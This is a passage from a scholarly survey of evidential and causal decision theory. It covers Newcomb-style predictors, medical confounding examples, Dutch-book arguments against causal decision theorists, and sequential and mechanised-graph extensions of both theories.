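The other reply is that a distribution which includes the decision can distinguish the graphs. Suppose the doctor tosses a coin to decide whether to treat. The coin will be correlated with severity if treatment affects severity, but not if severity only affects whether doctors usually treat. This is correct, and a good reason to include the agent in the distribution. But most doctors have never prescribed by coin toss, so they have no frequencies to base those probabilities on. A doctor would probably fill them in by asking whether HAART makes people ill, so the causal belief would come before the probabilities.

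Treatments given in stages are harder, because one measurement can be both an effect of an earlier decision and an input to a later one. The critics used a version of the HAART example with two doses. Suppose that half of 800 patients are frail, though nobody records this, and that 60% of frail patients and 20% of robust ones die whatever drugs they get. A lottery gives half of each group a first dose, which improves their vital signs. Without the dose, all the frail patients and half the robust ones have poor vital signs; with it, half the frail patients and none of the robust ones do.

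| | Poor vital signs | Good vital signs | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dose | 100, of whom 60 die (60%) | 300, of whom 100 die (33%) | 400, of whom 160 die (40%) |
| No first dose | 300, of whom 140 die (47%) | 100, of whom 20 die (20%) | 400, of whom 160 die (40%) |

Doctors then look at the vital signs and give a second dose to 80% of patients with poor signs and 20% of those with good ones. Among patients who get both doses, 49% die, compared with 31% of those who get neither. Conditioning on vital signs doesn't remove the error, because the first dose looks harmful both among patients with poor signs and among those with good ones. Vital signs are a collider, affected by both the first dose and frailty, so a patient who still has poor signs after a dose must be frail.

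The correct calculation for a plan of two doses weights the death rates by how common each kind of vital sign is after a first dose, which gives 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 33.3% = 40%. The same method gives 0.75 × 46.7% + 0.25 × 20% = 40% for a plan of no doses. Statisticians call this the g-formula. A follower of EDT can arrive at it by conditioning each decision only on what the doctor knew at the time. To do this with somebody else's records, she has to know which measurements came before which decisions, and that nothing else affected both the decisions and the patients' survival. The order of events is arguably not causal information, but it isn't part of a bare probability distribution either. The assumption that nothing else affected both is much harder to state without mentioning causes.

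A further difficulty arises when the agent can't observe something that influences her choice. Suppose a doctor's choices depend partly on how ill her patients look, but she doesn't notice this. If her patients resemble the original 1,000, her decision to treat is evidence of a severe case, and the probability of death really is 49% given that she treats and 24% given that she doesn't. Under EDT, she should then withhold the drug, although she knows that it would help both kinds of patient. She can't condition on an impression she is unaware of, and she has no good reason to assume that it doesn't influence her.

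### Acts with zero probability

The proof also divides by P(x | z), which is impossible if that probability is zero. Suppose a hospital treats every severe case. Then P(death | untreated, severe) is zero divided by zero, and a doctor following EDT cannot compare treating with not treating. She seems to need the comparison, because part of the reason for treating every severe case is that untreated patients would do worse.

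Intervening avoids the division, but the model must then specify how an untreated severe case would fare. A causal model written as equations specifies this because its equation for death covers combinations of severity and treatment that never occur, whereas a graph with probabilities taken only from the hospital's records leaves it unspecified. CDT is therefore better off only if the agent has causal beliefs that go beyond the data.

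Defenders of EDT usually answer by adding a small chance of error to every decision and letting it shrink towards zero. But, as with the agent disturbed by cosmic rays, the result can depend on the kind of error. If the pharmacy forgets severe patients at random, 80% of those it forgets will die, however rarely it forgets them. If doctors leave a severe case untreated only when they expect the patient to die that night, the death rate will be close to 100%, however rare such cases are. Choosing the random error because it gives the answer we want amounts to choosing an intervention.

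### When the best act is to leave things alone

In all these medical cases, a follower of EDT can reach the causal answer if she conditions on the right things. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, published in the philosophy journal *Ergo*, argues that this strategy fails for some everyday decisions with no misleading common cause. Suppose someone's computer usually works but sometimes freezes. She knows nothing about repairing computers, and there is no repair shop nearby. She should leave it alone, for two reasons:

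- Leaving the computer alone won't change the probability that it works.
- Trying to repair it will lower that probability.

These claims imply that leaving it alone is best, even if she can't put a number on any of the probabilities. Vassend thinks a decision theory should be able to represent this inference. The natural way to represent it in EDT is to compare P(works | act) with P(works). But P(works) has to be an average of the conditional probabilities for her possible acts. For the same reason, a student who is 20% confident of passing if she studies, and 20% confident if she doesn't, can't be 90% confident of passing. If one act leaves the probability unchanged and every other act lowers it, the average is below P(works), which is a contradiction.

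Vassend also describes a system with three parts, in which U influences X, and the system works when the two match. Suppose U is in each of two states half the time, and X matches it 90% of the time. If the agent forces X into either state, it no longer follows U, and they match only half the time. With 80% confidence that she will leave the system alone and 20% that she will interfere, the two theories give:

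| | Leave it alone | Force X | Probability before she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | 90% | 50% | 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82% |
| CDT | 90% | 50% | 90%, for the undisturbed system |

Under EDT, the probability that the system works rises from 82% to 90% if the agent leaves it alone and goes to the cinema. Conditioning on a confounder can't remove this difference, because nothing in the example influences both the agent's act and the system. Conditioning on another variable can't remove it either, because the same averaging applies within any group of cases.

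EDT still recommends the right act, as 90% is more than 50%. Vassend objects that an evidentialist has no good way to arrive at these numbers. In the causal version, the agent compares one distribution for the system by itself with another for the system with her acting on it. An evidentialist could copy both distributions, but the difference between them seems to be causal. If an evidentialist may take her conditional probabilities from any source, she could set P(cancer | smoke) to 30% in the smoking-gene story, and there would be no dispute left between EDT and CDT.

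This is a fair challenge to anyone who defends EDT as a bare formula. But an evidentialist can answer that the probabilities must be her real degrees of belief, given her evidence. Someone who knows only the smoking figures should become 42% confident of cancer when she learns that she smokes, and she can't simply choose to be 30% confident instead.

The alleged contradiction is also less serious than it looks. Vassend supposes that a computer freezes about once every three weeks, so its owner should be about two-thirds confident that it will work next week. If there is a 10% chance that she will attempt a repair, and doing so would reduce the probability to one-third, EDT makes her overall confidence about 63%. Vassend finds it strange that her forecast for the computer should depend on her forecast of her own acts, but this doesn't seem strange when those acts could affect whether it works.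 The past frequency comes from weeks when nobody attempted a repair, so it is evidence about P(works | left alone), which is the probability she needs.

Vassend's proof also assumes that the agent gives a positive probability to interfering. If she is certain that she will leave the computer alone, the other acts have no weight in the average, and both claims can be true. This requires probabilities conditional on acts she is certain she won't perform, which Vassend allows by treating conditional probability as basic rather than as a ratio. The argument does show that an agent who might interfere can't use her overall probability to describe how the system behaves by itself. An evidentialist has to use the probability conditional on not interfering, and it is debatable whether she needs the concept of a cause to recognise it.

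### Price's proposal: causal beliefs as advice about evidence

These arguments have all concerned whether the agent's causal beliefs or her conditional probabilities come first. Price (2011) holds in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* that the two are much more closely connected than this suggests. He thinks a belief is causal because of its role in a deliberating agent's judgments of how probable outcomes are given her acts.

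Price models his account of causal dependence on the relation between chance and confidence. Lewis held that someone who knows the chance of an event should be confident in it to that degree, unless she has evidence that bypasses the chance, such as a reliable crystal ball's prediction. The philosopher Ned Hall proposed treating chance as an expert at weighing evidence, whose advice already takes such information into account. Price treats causal dependence as an expert on a narrower question. Roughly, B depends causally on A if an expert agent, calculating the value of bringing about A, would make P(B | A) different from P(B). On this account, CDT is EDT plus the principle that causal beliefs should guide one's probabilities for outcomes given acts.

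To show that Lewis's own views are in tension, Price invents a game with a fair coin. A correct bet on heads wins $100, a correct bet on tails wins $50, and a wrong bet loses nothing. A reliable seer tells the player that when she bets, the coin lands tails 99% of the time. Given this information, a bet on heads has an expected value of $1 and a bet on tails $49.50. Lewis's view of crystal balls implies that she should use the information and bet on tails.

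If she can also decline to bet, the seer's information is conditional on her placing a bet, and Lewis's version of CDT excludes probabilities that are conditional on acts. The coin is still fair unconditionally, so heads is worth $50 and tails $25. It would be odd if the option of refusing a free bet changed which bet was best. Price concludes that evidence should take priority over causation, just as Lewis already accepts that it takes priority over chance.

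A causal decision theorist can reply that Newcomb's problem is different. Someone who bets on tails and wins would have won nothing by betting on heads, whereas a one-boxer who finds the million would have had $1,000 more if she had taken both boxes. Price rejects the claim about the one-boxer. He argues that if the million depends evidentially on her choice, from her own point of view, then it also depends causally on it, and she would have lost the million by taking two boxes.

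Price uses a lottery test to avoid the conclusion that people can rid themselves of the cancer gene by not smoking. The test is whether the correlation would survive if a random device made the choice, and the same kind of test would distinguish the graphs of Newcomb's problem. People forbidden to smoke by a lottery would carry the gene as often as anyone else, so EDT, properly applied, lets the agent smoke. In Newcomb's problem, if a seer could foresee even the lottery's result, people assigned to one box would still find the million, so the agent should take one box. With a realistic predictor, the correlation would not survive the lottery, and Price expects EDT to recommend two boxes.

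An agent's actual choice is not random, so Price has to explain why she may reason as if it were. He argues that a person who is still making up her mind can't treat her act as something to predict from earlier facts. If somebody told her that her genes would make her smoke, she could decide not to. She should therefore ignore any correlation between her act and facts that she could in principle learn before deciding. Price admits that this ties causation to the nature of free choice, and that nobody has yet worked out a detailed model of how evidence works during deliberation.

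If Price is right, both sides have to give something up. Causal decision theorists can keep the ordinary concept of a cause and accept that causal beliefs sometimes shouldn't guide choice, or keep CDT and accept that the agent influences the contents of the boxes when a predictor passes the lottery test. Either way, the agent should take one box when the predictor passes. Evidentialists have to stop relying on any correlation that random assignment would remove. Two-boxers can still object that Price has changed the meaning of "cause". Price replies that they owe an explanation of why causation in their sense should guide choice, and takes Lewis's standoff as a sign that no such explanation is available.

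The proposal does help the doctor who responds to her patients' appearance without noticing. She could in principle find out how ill they are before she decides, so she should ignore the correlation and use 32.5% and 45% instead of 49% and 24%. But these are the figures for patients whom a lottery assigned to treatment, which is an intervention. Price can say that the doctor's point of view as an agent explains why interventions matter to her, but a causal decision theorist can reply that Price has used an intervention to decide which evidence counts.

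## 2018 to 2021: betting arguments against separate causal expectations

Price asked causal decision theorists to explain why causal beliefs should guide choice when they depart from the evidence. Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the computer scientists Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer then argued that departing from the evidence costs money. In their examples, a bookmaker or seller profits from an agent because her causal expectation for an act differs from her conditional expectation.

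### What a Dutch book is

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together guarantee her a loss. Suppose someone is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and 50% confident that it won't. She should regard $0.60 as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and $0.50 as a fair price for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker who sells her both tickets collects $1.10 and pays out $1 whatever the weather.

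The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* states the general theorem that if someone's betting prices break the laws of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss to one side. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved a converse in 1955, which says roughly that no such set exists if the prices obey the laws. Many philosophers conclude that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. In these arguments, the bookmaker must not win by knowing more than the agent, since anyone who knows the result of a race can beat someone who doesn't.

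### Demski's argument

Demski published a first version of his argument in *Dutch-Booking CDT* and replaced it in 2020 with a more rigorous one. He uses "CDT" broadly, for any method that evaluates acts by counterfactuals, so the argument also applies to agents who set the output of their algorithm.

For example, suppose the woman in the smoking gene case is 50% confident that she will smoke. Her causal expectation for smoking is −20 and her conditional expectation is −32. A bookmaker offers her a certificate that is valid only if she smokes. It pays −20 − U, where U is the utility she gets from smoking and her health. If she smokes and gets cancer, U is −90 and she receives 70 units. If she stays healthy, U is 10 and she pays 30.

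1. Before she decides, the bookmaker offers the certificate for 2 units. At this point her smoking is an event to predict like any other, so she uses her ordinary conditional probabilities. The certificate is worth 0.42 × 70 − 0.58 × 30 = 12 if she smokes and nothing if she abstains. Since she is 50% confident that she will smoke, it is worth 6 overall, and she buys it.
2. While she is deciding, the bookmaker offers to buy it back for 1 unit. Selling is now part of what she is choosing, so under CDT she evaluates it with the intervention probabilities. If she smokes, the certificate is worth 0.30 × 70 − 0.70 × 30 = 0. If she abstains, it is void.
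3. She therefore sells it whichever act she chooses, and has lost 1 unit for nothing.

Including the 2 units she has already paid, her causal expectations in the second step are:

| | Keep the certificate | Sell it back |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −22 | −21 |
| Abstain | −32 | −31 |

Before the choice, the certificate for any act a is worth P(a) times the size of the gap between the causal and conditional expectations, but during the choice it is worth nothing. If the conditional expectation is higher, the bookmaker reverses the payments.

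The bookmaker needs only her two expectations and her probability of smoking, which she knows too. He doesn't need to know what she will do or whether she carries the gene. By the second step she is considering a particular act, but Demski argues that this gives her no new evidence that she will perform it. Even if it did, she sells in every case, and someone who can foresee that she will always want to sell at a loss should not have bought.

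Demski claims that an agent's causal and conditional expectations should agree for any act she might perform, but he does not conclude that EDT is right.

### When the bookmaker can't collect

The argument covers only acts the agent gives positive probability, and the possible loss shrinks with that probability. In the smoking case, the loss also shrinks as she becomes sure that she will smoke. If q is her confidence that she will smoke, her overall probability of cancer is 0.42q + 0.18(1 − q), and CDT uses this figure for both acts. If the certificate's terms are adjusted to match, it is worth 24q(1 − q) units before she chooses. That is 6 units when q is 50%, about 0.24 when q is 99%, and nothing when she is certain.

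A follower of CDT who works out in advance that she is going to smoke is therefore safe. Demski accepts this, but gives two reasons why it doesn't save CDT. The first is that real agents often don't know what they will do, because they are still deliberating. The second is that a theory of rational choice should give good advice to people who don't always follow it. Defenders of CDT already rely on the second point when they use the smoking case against EDT, since it is hard to see how a consistent follower of either theory could be in that situation.

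The bets must also not affect the later choice, since a bet on one's own act can be a reason to perform it. In the example, the certificate has a causal value of zero when she chooses, so it doesn't favour either act. To be safer, the bookmaker can divide all the payments by a thousand. Demski concedes that this is not completely convincing.

A more serious objection concerns when she calculates her causal expectation. As she decides to smoke, she becomes more confident that she carries the gene, and her causal expectation for smoking falls from −20 towards −32. The certificate still refers to −20. By the time she is nearly certain to smoke, it is worth about 12 units to her under CDT as well, so she won't sell it for 1. If the bookmaker instead writes the certificate in terms of her final expectation, she can foresee that it will be worthless and won't buy it. Demski answers that the argument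 applies to acts that still have a positive probability just before the decision. The argument therefore seems to work against an agent who stays unsure until she acts and doesn't revise her expectations along the way, but not against one who keeps track of her own deliberation.

### The cosmic-ray objection

In the first version of the argument, the agent bets while choosing and reverses the bet afterwards. If someone with an appointment with Death is undecided between Damascus and Aleppo, her causal probability of survival is one half. She therefore pays 1 unit for a bet that returns 3 if she survives. Once she has chosen, she is sure that she will die, so she sells the bet for half a unit and loses half a unit overall.

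A commenter on that version applied the same argument to an agent that can take a left path, worth 0, or a right path, worth −10. Almost the only thing that would make the agent go right is a cosmic ray striking its circuits, which would also reduce its payoff by 1,000 units. The agent's causal expectation for going right is −10, while its conditional expectation is −1,010.

To exploit this gap, the bookmaker has to get the agent to go right. He could charge 1 unit for a bet that pays 12 if the agent goes right and no ray strikes it. Going right is then worth −10 − 1 + 12 = 1, which is better than going left. But because going right is now sensible, it is no longer evidence of damage. The gap disappears, and the agent has no reason to sell the bet back cheaply. The commenter concluded that the argument works in the case of Death but not in every case where the two expectations differ.

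Demski answered by reversing the order of the bets, as in his later version, and making them tiny. Suppose the chance of a ray is one in a million.

- Before the decision, the agent can pay a millionth of a unit to receive 2 units if a ray strikes and it goes right. This is worth about 2 millionths, so it accepts.
- During the decision, the agent can receive a tenth of a millionth by agreeing to pay 2 units in the same event. It is about to go left, and on the supposition that it goes left the event can't happen, so this looks like free money.

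The two payments of 2 units cancel, and the agent has lost 0.9 millionths of a unit. Stakes this small don't make the right path attractive, which answers the objection as the commenter stated it.

But the second step assumes that deciding to go left guarantees going left. An agent that knows about cosmic rays can represent its decision and its movement as two variables, with the ray acting between them. It will then see that it may go right even if it decides to go left, and that agreeing to pay 2 units costs about 2 millionths of a unit on average. It will therefore refuse to agree in exchange for only a tenth of a millionth. A follower of CDT can thus avoid the loss without changing the theory, so the example mainly shows that one should be careful about which variable counts as the act.

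### Two boxes at a dollar each

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a case in which the agent loses money on average by making a single choice. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer can take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both believe her prediction is accurate with probability 0.75. He has no way to randomise that she can't predict.

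| Seller's prediction | Buyer's probability for it | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| He buys box 1 | p₁ | Empty | $3 |
| He buys box 2 | p₂ | $3 | Empty |
| He buys neither | p₀ | $3 | $3 |

The probability of money is p₂ + p₀ for box 1 and p₁ + p₀ for box 2. These add up to 1 + p₀, because the three predictions exhaust the possibilities, so at least one of them is one half or more. Since the buyer can't affect yesterday's prediction, CDT values that box at $1.50 or more, at least $0.50 above its price, and recommends buying a box.

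But whichever box he buys contains money with probability only 0.25, so he pays $1 for a box worth $0.75 on average. EDT uses this probability from the start and recommends buying neither box. The follower of CDT uses it only once he has paid, and even before buying he can foresee that he will regret the purchase.

Oesterheld and Conitzer add a second step to make the loss certain. On Monday, after making her prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. She does not try to predict whether the buyer will accept, and he can't commit in advance to what he will do on Tuesday. He knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday unless he cancels. On Monday he treats that purchase as an event to predict, so he uses the conditional probabilities and expects to lose $0.25. He therefore pays the $0.20 to cancel, although he could have declined both offers and lost nothing.

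His valuation changes between Monday and Tuesday for the same reason as in Demski's argument. Tuesday's choice causes the trouble, because even a follower of EDT would pay on Monday if she knew she would follow CDT on Tuesday. The seller also doesn't need to know more than the buyer, since a third person could make the prediction and fill the boxes, and the seller could sell them without looking inside.

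### Can the buyer avoid the loss?

The seller only has to predict the buyer slightly better than chance, which weakens an objection a causal decision theorist might raise, that nobody could predict him well enough. Suppose she is right 55% of the time about which box he will take, and puts $2.10 in the other one. Under CDT, at least one box is worth $1.05 or more, but the box he buys is worth on average 0.45 × $2.10, or about $0.95. Most people are at least this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost. If the buyer is a deterministic program and the seller has its source code, she can predict it perfectly.

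Tossing a coin would make the buyer unpredictable, but CDT never strictly prefers this to buying the box that looks better. And if the seller can see him tossing a coin, she can empty both boxes. Randomising would then cause him to lose money, so CDT advises against it, and he goes back to choosing a box himself.

Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, objects that Oesterheld and Conitzer evaluate the boxes using the beliefs the buyer had before deliberating. On the version of CDT that Schwarz prefers, a rational act must have the highest expected utility at the time of choice. Once the buyer settles on box 1, he should expect it to be empty and prefer box 2. The same goes for box 2, and if he settles on buying neither, he should expect money in both. He can't rationally choose any of these options, so he should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how his indecision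 will end, each box is about as likely to be full as empty, and whichever he ends up taking brings an average profit of $0.50. He should then refuse to pay on Monday, and he will do better than a follower of EDT, who gets nothing.

If the seller can foresee how the buyer's indecision will end, no choice is stable, and neither is any state of indecision. Schwarz finds not buying intuitively better than buying, but could also understand someone who thought that rationality does not settle the choice. In that case, a buyer who expects to foolishly buy a box on Tuesday may be right to pay $0.20 to prevent it. This view avoids the embarrassing advice to buy a box, but it gives the buyer no advice in a situation that a good predictor could arrange.

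Oesterheld and Conitzer consider other changes to CDT. Jeffrey's requirement of ratifiability doesn't help, because none of the three options is ratifiable. The buyer could instead evaluate whole plans on Monday and stick to the best one. This avoids the certain loss, because declining both offers is better than paying $0.20. Planning ahead makes no difference when there is only one choice, however, and it is unclear what it recommends if the buyer's wife, who shares his bank account, makes Monday's decision.

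Another option is to keep several probability distributions and judge each act by the one on which it does worst. If box 1 is probably empty on one distribution and box 2 on another, the buyer declines both, but he still takes two boxes in Newcomb's problem. *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* (Solomon 2025) makes a similar suggestion about a closely related case by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells, in which CDT seems to recommend a risky option over a safe one. Solomon shows that CDT does so only for risk-neutral agents. A risk-averse buyer might likewise refuse a box with a causal value of $1.50, but the seller could raise the prize to nearly $4 and still expect a profit. These proposals defend CDT by changing how it handles uncertainty, without making an act's value depend on what the act indicates.

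### Ahmed's two-stage choices

Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* contains earlier cases in which CDT seems to go wrong when an agent makes two choices in a row. In one, Newcomb Insurance, the transparent box is empty and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected one-boxing. After choosing, but before seeing the contents, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 if correct and loses $75 otherwise, while a bet that it was wrong wins $75 if correct and loses $25 otherwise.

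| | Predicted one box | Predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet on "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet on "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet on "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet on "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

Since the predictor is reliable, she will bet on "right". Given that she knows this, CDT lets her take either one box or two, depending on what she thinks the predictor expected. But both sequences are dominated, because in both columns the first row is worse than the fourth and the third is worse than the second. Ahmed argues that two-boxers have no reason to reject dominated acts while accepting dominated sequences of acts.

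*Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* replies that an agent should treat her future choices like another person's acts. Someone taking one box can't also make herself bet on "wrong" later, just as neither player in a Prisoner's Dilemma can make both stay silent. The comparison is imperfect because prisoners usually have different interests, whereas the agent wants the same total at both stages and learns nothing important in between. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* acknowledges this puzzle and answers that whether two choices form one decision depends on whether she controls both at once.

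The second case, Psycho Insurance, involves a guaranteed loss. Pressing a button costs $1 if the predictor expected it and pays $1 if not, while not pressing pays nothing. The agent can then take a bet that wins $0.50 if the prediction was right and loses $1.50 if it was wrong. If she presses the button and takes the bet, she loses $0.50 whether the prediction was right (−$1 + $0.50) or wrong ($1 − $1.50). Ahmed argues that CDT recommends this sequence if she is more than 50% confident that the predictor expected her to press.

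Schwarz, in *A dutch book against CDT?*, answers that this confidence should not survive her deliberation. If she takes account of the later bet, there are three stable states:

- She decides to press, and expects to lose $0.50.
- She decides not to press, and expects to gain $0.50.
- She stays evenly undecided, and expects to break even.

Schwarz thinks the agent should choose the best of these, whatever she believed at the start. She then leaves the button alone and wins the bet. A version of CDT that permits any stable state seems to allow the certain loss, but Schwarz doubts that it does. Suppose the agent is sure that the predictor expected her to press. If she left the button alone, she might conclude that the prediction was wrong and decline the bet, ending up with $0. Pressing would then not be stable.

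Schwarz finds one of Gallow's cases harder. An agent takes box A, B or C, and can then pay $60 to swap it for the next box in the cycle from A to B to C and back to A. A predictor has foreseen which box she will end up with and left it empty. The box after it in the cycle holds $100, and the box before it costs her $100 to open. Suppose she has taken A. If she plans to keep it, she expects A to be empty and B to hold $100, so swapping is better by $40. If she plans to swap, she expects A to cost her $100 and B to be empty, so swapping is also better by $40. CDT therefore recommends swapping, whichever box she took. If the predictor is perfect, an agent who follows CDT ends up with an empty box and a certain loss of $60, while one who follows EDT keeps her first box and breaks even.

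Staying undecided doesn't help the follower of CDT here, because swapping is better whatever she intends. Schwarz replies that the setup favours followers of EDT. Because the predictor expected her to swap, her first box costs her $100, whereas theirs is empty. This is close to Lewis's reply to the argument from riches, and is unlikely to persuade anyone who rejected that reply in Newcomb's problem.

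### Does losing to a predictor show irrationality?

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, it is hard to say why exposure to a Dutch book should matter. The agent might never meet a clever bookmaker, and could refuse to bet if she did. Someone could also reverse the bets and guarantee her a gain.

Arguments that rely on bets made at different times face further doubts. Mahtani, in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, counts an agent as incoherent only if she would accept as fair a set of bets that loses money however one interprets the claims in them. The arguments for the laws of probability pass this test, but the argument for Reflection, a principle that ties present beliefs to expected future ones, does not. Mahtani leaves open whether the argument for updating by conditioning passes. In response to the general doubts about Dutch books, Oesterheld and Conitzer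 reply that some of the most influential arguments for maximising expected utility are Dutch books, so it would be odd for a causal decision theorist to accept those but no others.

Their single-choice case avoids the worries about time. It also improves on the argument from riches, because two-boxers can say that they never had a chance of the million, whereas the buyer could have kept his dollar. The buyer loses only on average, and the two sides disagree about which probabilities to use for an average, but as soon as he has paid, the buyer himself expects to lose money. A two-boxer, by contrast, still thinks after choosing that she did $1,000 better than she would have with one box. This makes the case a strong objection to any CDT that uses beliefs from before deliberation, and a weaker one to Schwarz's version.

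Followers of EDT also act against their own earlier plans. If both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, a follower of EDT would pay beforehand to commit herself to taking one, but would take both after seeing inside. In Skyrms's example she pays $100,000 not to see the contents because she distrusts what she will do later, which is much the same reason the buyer pays $0.20 on Monday. A follower of EDT also pays the honest researcher after receiving the message about a scandal, though she would have committed herself to refusing if she could have done so beforehand. Predictors can therefore have an incentive to target followers of either theory.

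Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that CDT's inconsistency is worse than EDT's. In the transparent case, the agent sees the money between planning and acting, so her choice stops being evidence about it. Nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday. Demski adds that EDT is consistent over time whenever payoffs depend only on the acts the agent actually performs, not on what she would have done in other circumstances. These are good reasons to distinguish the cases, but they do not make EDT consistent in general.

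The Sleeping Beauty problem has produced Dutch books against both CDT and EDT. In the usual version, someone wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with no memory of the first waking. Halfers think she should be 50% confident of heads when she wakes, and thirders say one third. *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) adds a new argument to Hitchcock's earlier one against halfers who follow CDT, so followers of CDT are open to a Dutch book on either view. It argues that CDT is at fault because it lets an agent's choice depend on the values of outcomes she knows are impossible. Rachael Briggs had already constructed a Dutch book against thirders who follow EDT, and Conitzer published another against followers of EDT in 2015.

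### What a counterfactual module would have to match

If Demski's argument is sound, a counterfactual module's probabilities must match the agent's conditional beliefs for any act she might perform, so they must reflect what her acts indicate. The module doesn't need information about how much she values health or smoking, because the bookmaker could have exploited the gap between 42% and 30% with a bet on cancer alone. Utility can therefore still be calculated separately.

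The argument doesn't establish which probability should change. The woman could raise her intervention probability for smoking to 42%, or she could come to believe that her own choice resembles a lottery's and lower her conditional probability to 30%, as Price would have her do. Either change would close the gap and protect her from the bookmaker. The second change is harder to make in Newcomb's problem, because she would have to believe that her choice is no evidence of what a reliable predictor foresaw. That might be reasonable if she knew at least as much as the predictor did about what she was going to do. Demski points out that EDT recommends taking both boxes in that case.

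Demski also divides decision theory into two questions, what the right counterfactuals are and how to use them. He regards equality with conditional expectations as almost the most boring possible answer to the first question, and one that leaves most of the interesting work to the second. A separate module would still have to supply probabilities for acts that the agent is certain she won't perform. For these acts, Demski has only the weaker result that a CDT agent can prefer performing the act and paying to cancel a bet over performing the act alone. The bookmaker collects nothing from this preference unless the agent performs the act.

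## 2015 to 2026: theorems and experiments on acting from a causal model

Several of the betting arguments depend on an agent who chooses more than once, and neither EDT nor CDT was designed to account for later choices. Everitt, Leike and Hutter extended both rules to a series of choices in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2018, first released in 2015). They had artificial agents in mind, since other programs may have access to an agent's source code and predict what the agent will do. In their model, the world has a hidden state that can influence both what the agent does and what she observes. At each step, up to a fixed last one, she acts and then observes something that has a utility. A policy specifies what she will do after every possible series of acts and observations.

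### One causal rule, two evidential ones

A follower of EDT needs the probability of the next observation given her next act to evaluate that act. But if she already has a plan for the later steps, she could condition on her whole policy instead. The act and the policy are different evidence, so EDT splits into an action version and a policy version.

Suppose an agent faces Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, initially thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty, and can look inside before choosing. One policy is to look and then take one box whatever she sees. The action version conditions only on looking, which is no evidence about the contents, so it values the policy at $500,000. The policy version also conditions on the later one-boxing, which makes the million 99% likely, so it values the same policy at $990,000. Neither version recommends this policy, because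 Everitt and colleagues require each later act to be best when it is taken, and under either version someone who has seen the contents does better by taking two boxes. Both versions therefore recommend taking one box without looking.

In CDT, by contrast, Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on the whole policy always gives the next observation the same probability as intervening on the next act alone. Intervening on a later act deletes the arrows into it, so supposing that act gives no evidence about the hidden state, and a later act can't influence an earlier observation.

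The two versions of EDT recommend different acts in an example with a parasite that attracts its hosts to cats. Half the population is infected. An untreated infection costs 10 units and petting a kitten is worth 1. The agent can first pay 4 units to a doctor who will remove any infection. Of 1,000 people who skip the doctor, the model implies:

| | Infected | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Meet no kitten | 400 | 0 |
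| Meet a kitten and pet it | 80 | 100 |
| Meet a kitten and leave it alone | 20 | 400 |

Petting is evidence of infection, so both versions recommend leaving the kitten alone. The action version gives skipping the doctor a value of 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (20/420) × (−10), or about −4.3, so the agent sees the doctor. The policy version gives it a value of −3.5, so she doesn't. Informally, she would not pet a kitten if she met one, which suggests that she is healthy. CDT recommends seeing the doctor, because skipping the visit and petting any kitten she meets is worth −4.4.

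The figure of −3.5 depends on a second choice that the model, oddly, gives to people who meet no kitten. This choice has no effect, and half of them choose "no". Only 200 of the 400 people in the first row therefore follow the policy of choosing "no" throughout, along with the 420 in the last. Of these 620 people, 200 (32%) are infected and meet no kitten, compared with 40% before. Without the second choice, all 400 follow the policy, the share rises to 49%, and skipping the doctor is worth −5.1. The policy version would then choose the doctor too.

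This happens because the rule conditions on what the agent does along the way, whereas the informal explanation considers what she would do if she met a kitten. Suppose that 80% of infected people and 20% of healthy people have a disposition to pet kittens. Then only 20% of those without the disposition are infected, and for them skipping the doctor is worth −2. To reason this way, the agent needs a separate variable for her disposition.

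CDT also has a modelling problem, because its values can change when a model leaves out a hidden cause. In a simpler version with one choice and no doctor, 80% of infected people and 20% of healthy people pet the kitten. Under EDT, petting is worth −7 and leaving the kitten alone −2, while under CDT they are worth −4 and −5. If a modeller leaves out the hidden infection and instead gives illness a probability of 80% after petting and 20% after leaving the kitten alone, all the probabilities of acts and observations stay the same, and so do EDT's values. CDT's values change to −7 and −2, because the model now treats petting as a cause of illness. Everitt and colleagues say there is no general principle yet for deciding which uncertainty belongs in the hidden state.

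They conclude that neither rule is the final answer, because what counts is "whether you win", and CDT loses in Newcomb's problem while EDT loses in the parasite problem. But they seem to use two standards of winning. One-boxers win because they end up richer on average than two-boxers. By that standard, people who leave the kitten alone also win, since they average −2 and people who pet it average −7. Petting wins only if one compares people with the same infection status, and comparing people whose boxes have the same contents would make two-boxers the winners.

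One can defend both verdicts by considering an intervention on the agent's disposition instead of her act. Making her a one-boxer before the predictor examines her would lead the predictor to fill the box, but making her indifferent to kittens would not cure her.

### A node for the decision rule

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, build such dispositions into the graph. Each ordinary variable gets an extra parent, its mechanism, whose value sets the probabilities of that variable given its other parents. The mechanism of a choice is the agent's decision rule, for example "take one box". Newcomb's problem then has these arrows:

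- Decision rule → Choice → Payoff
- Decision rule → Prediction mechanism → Prediction → Payoff

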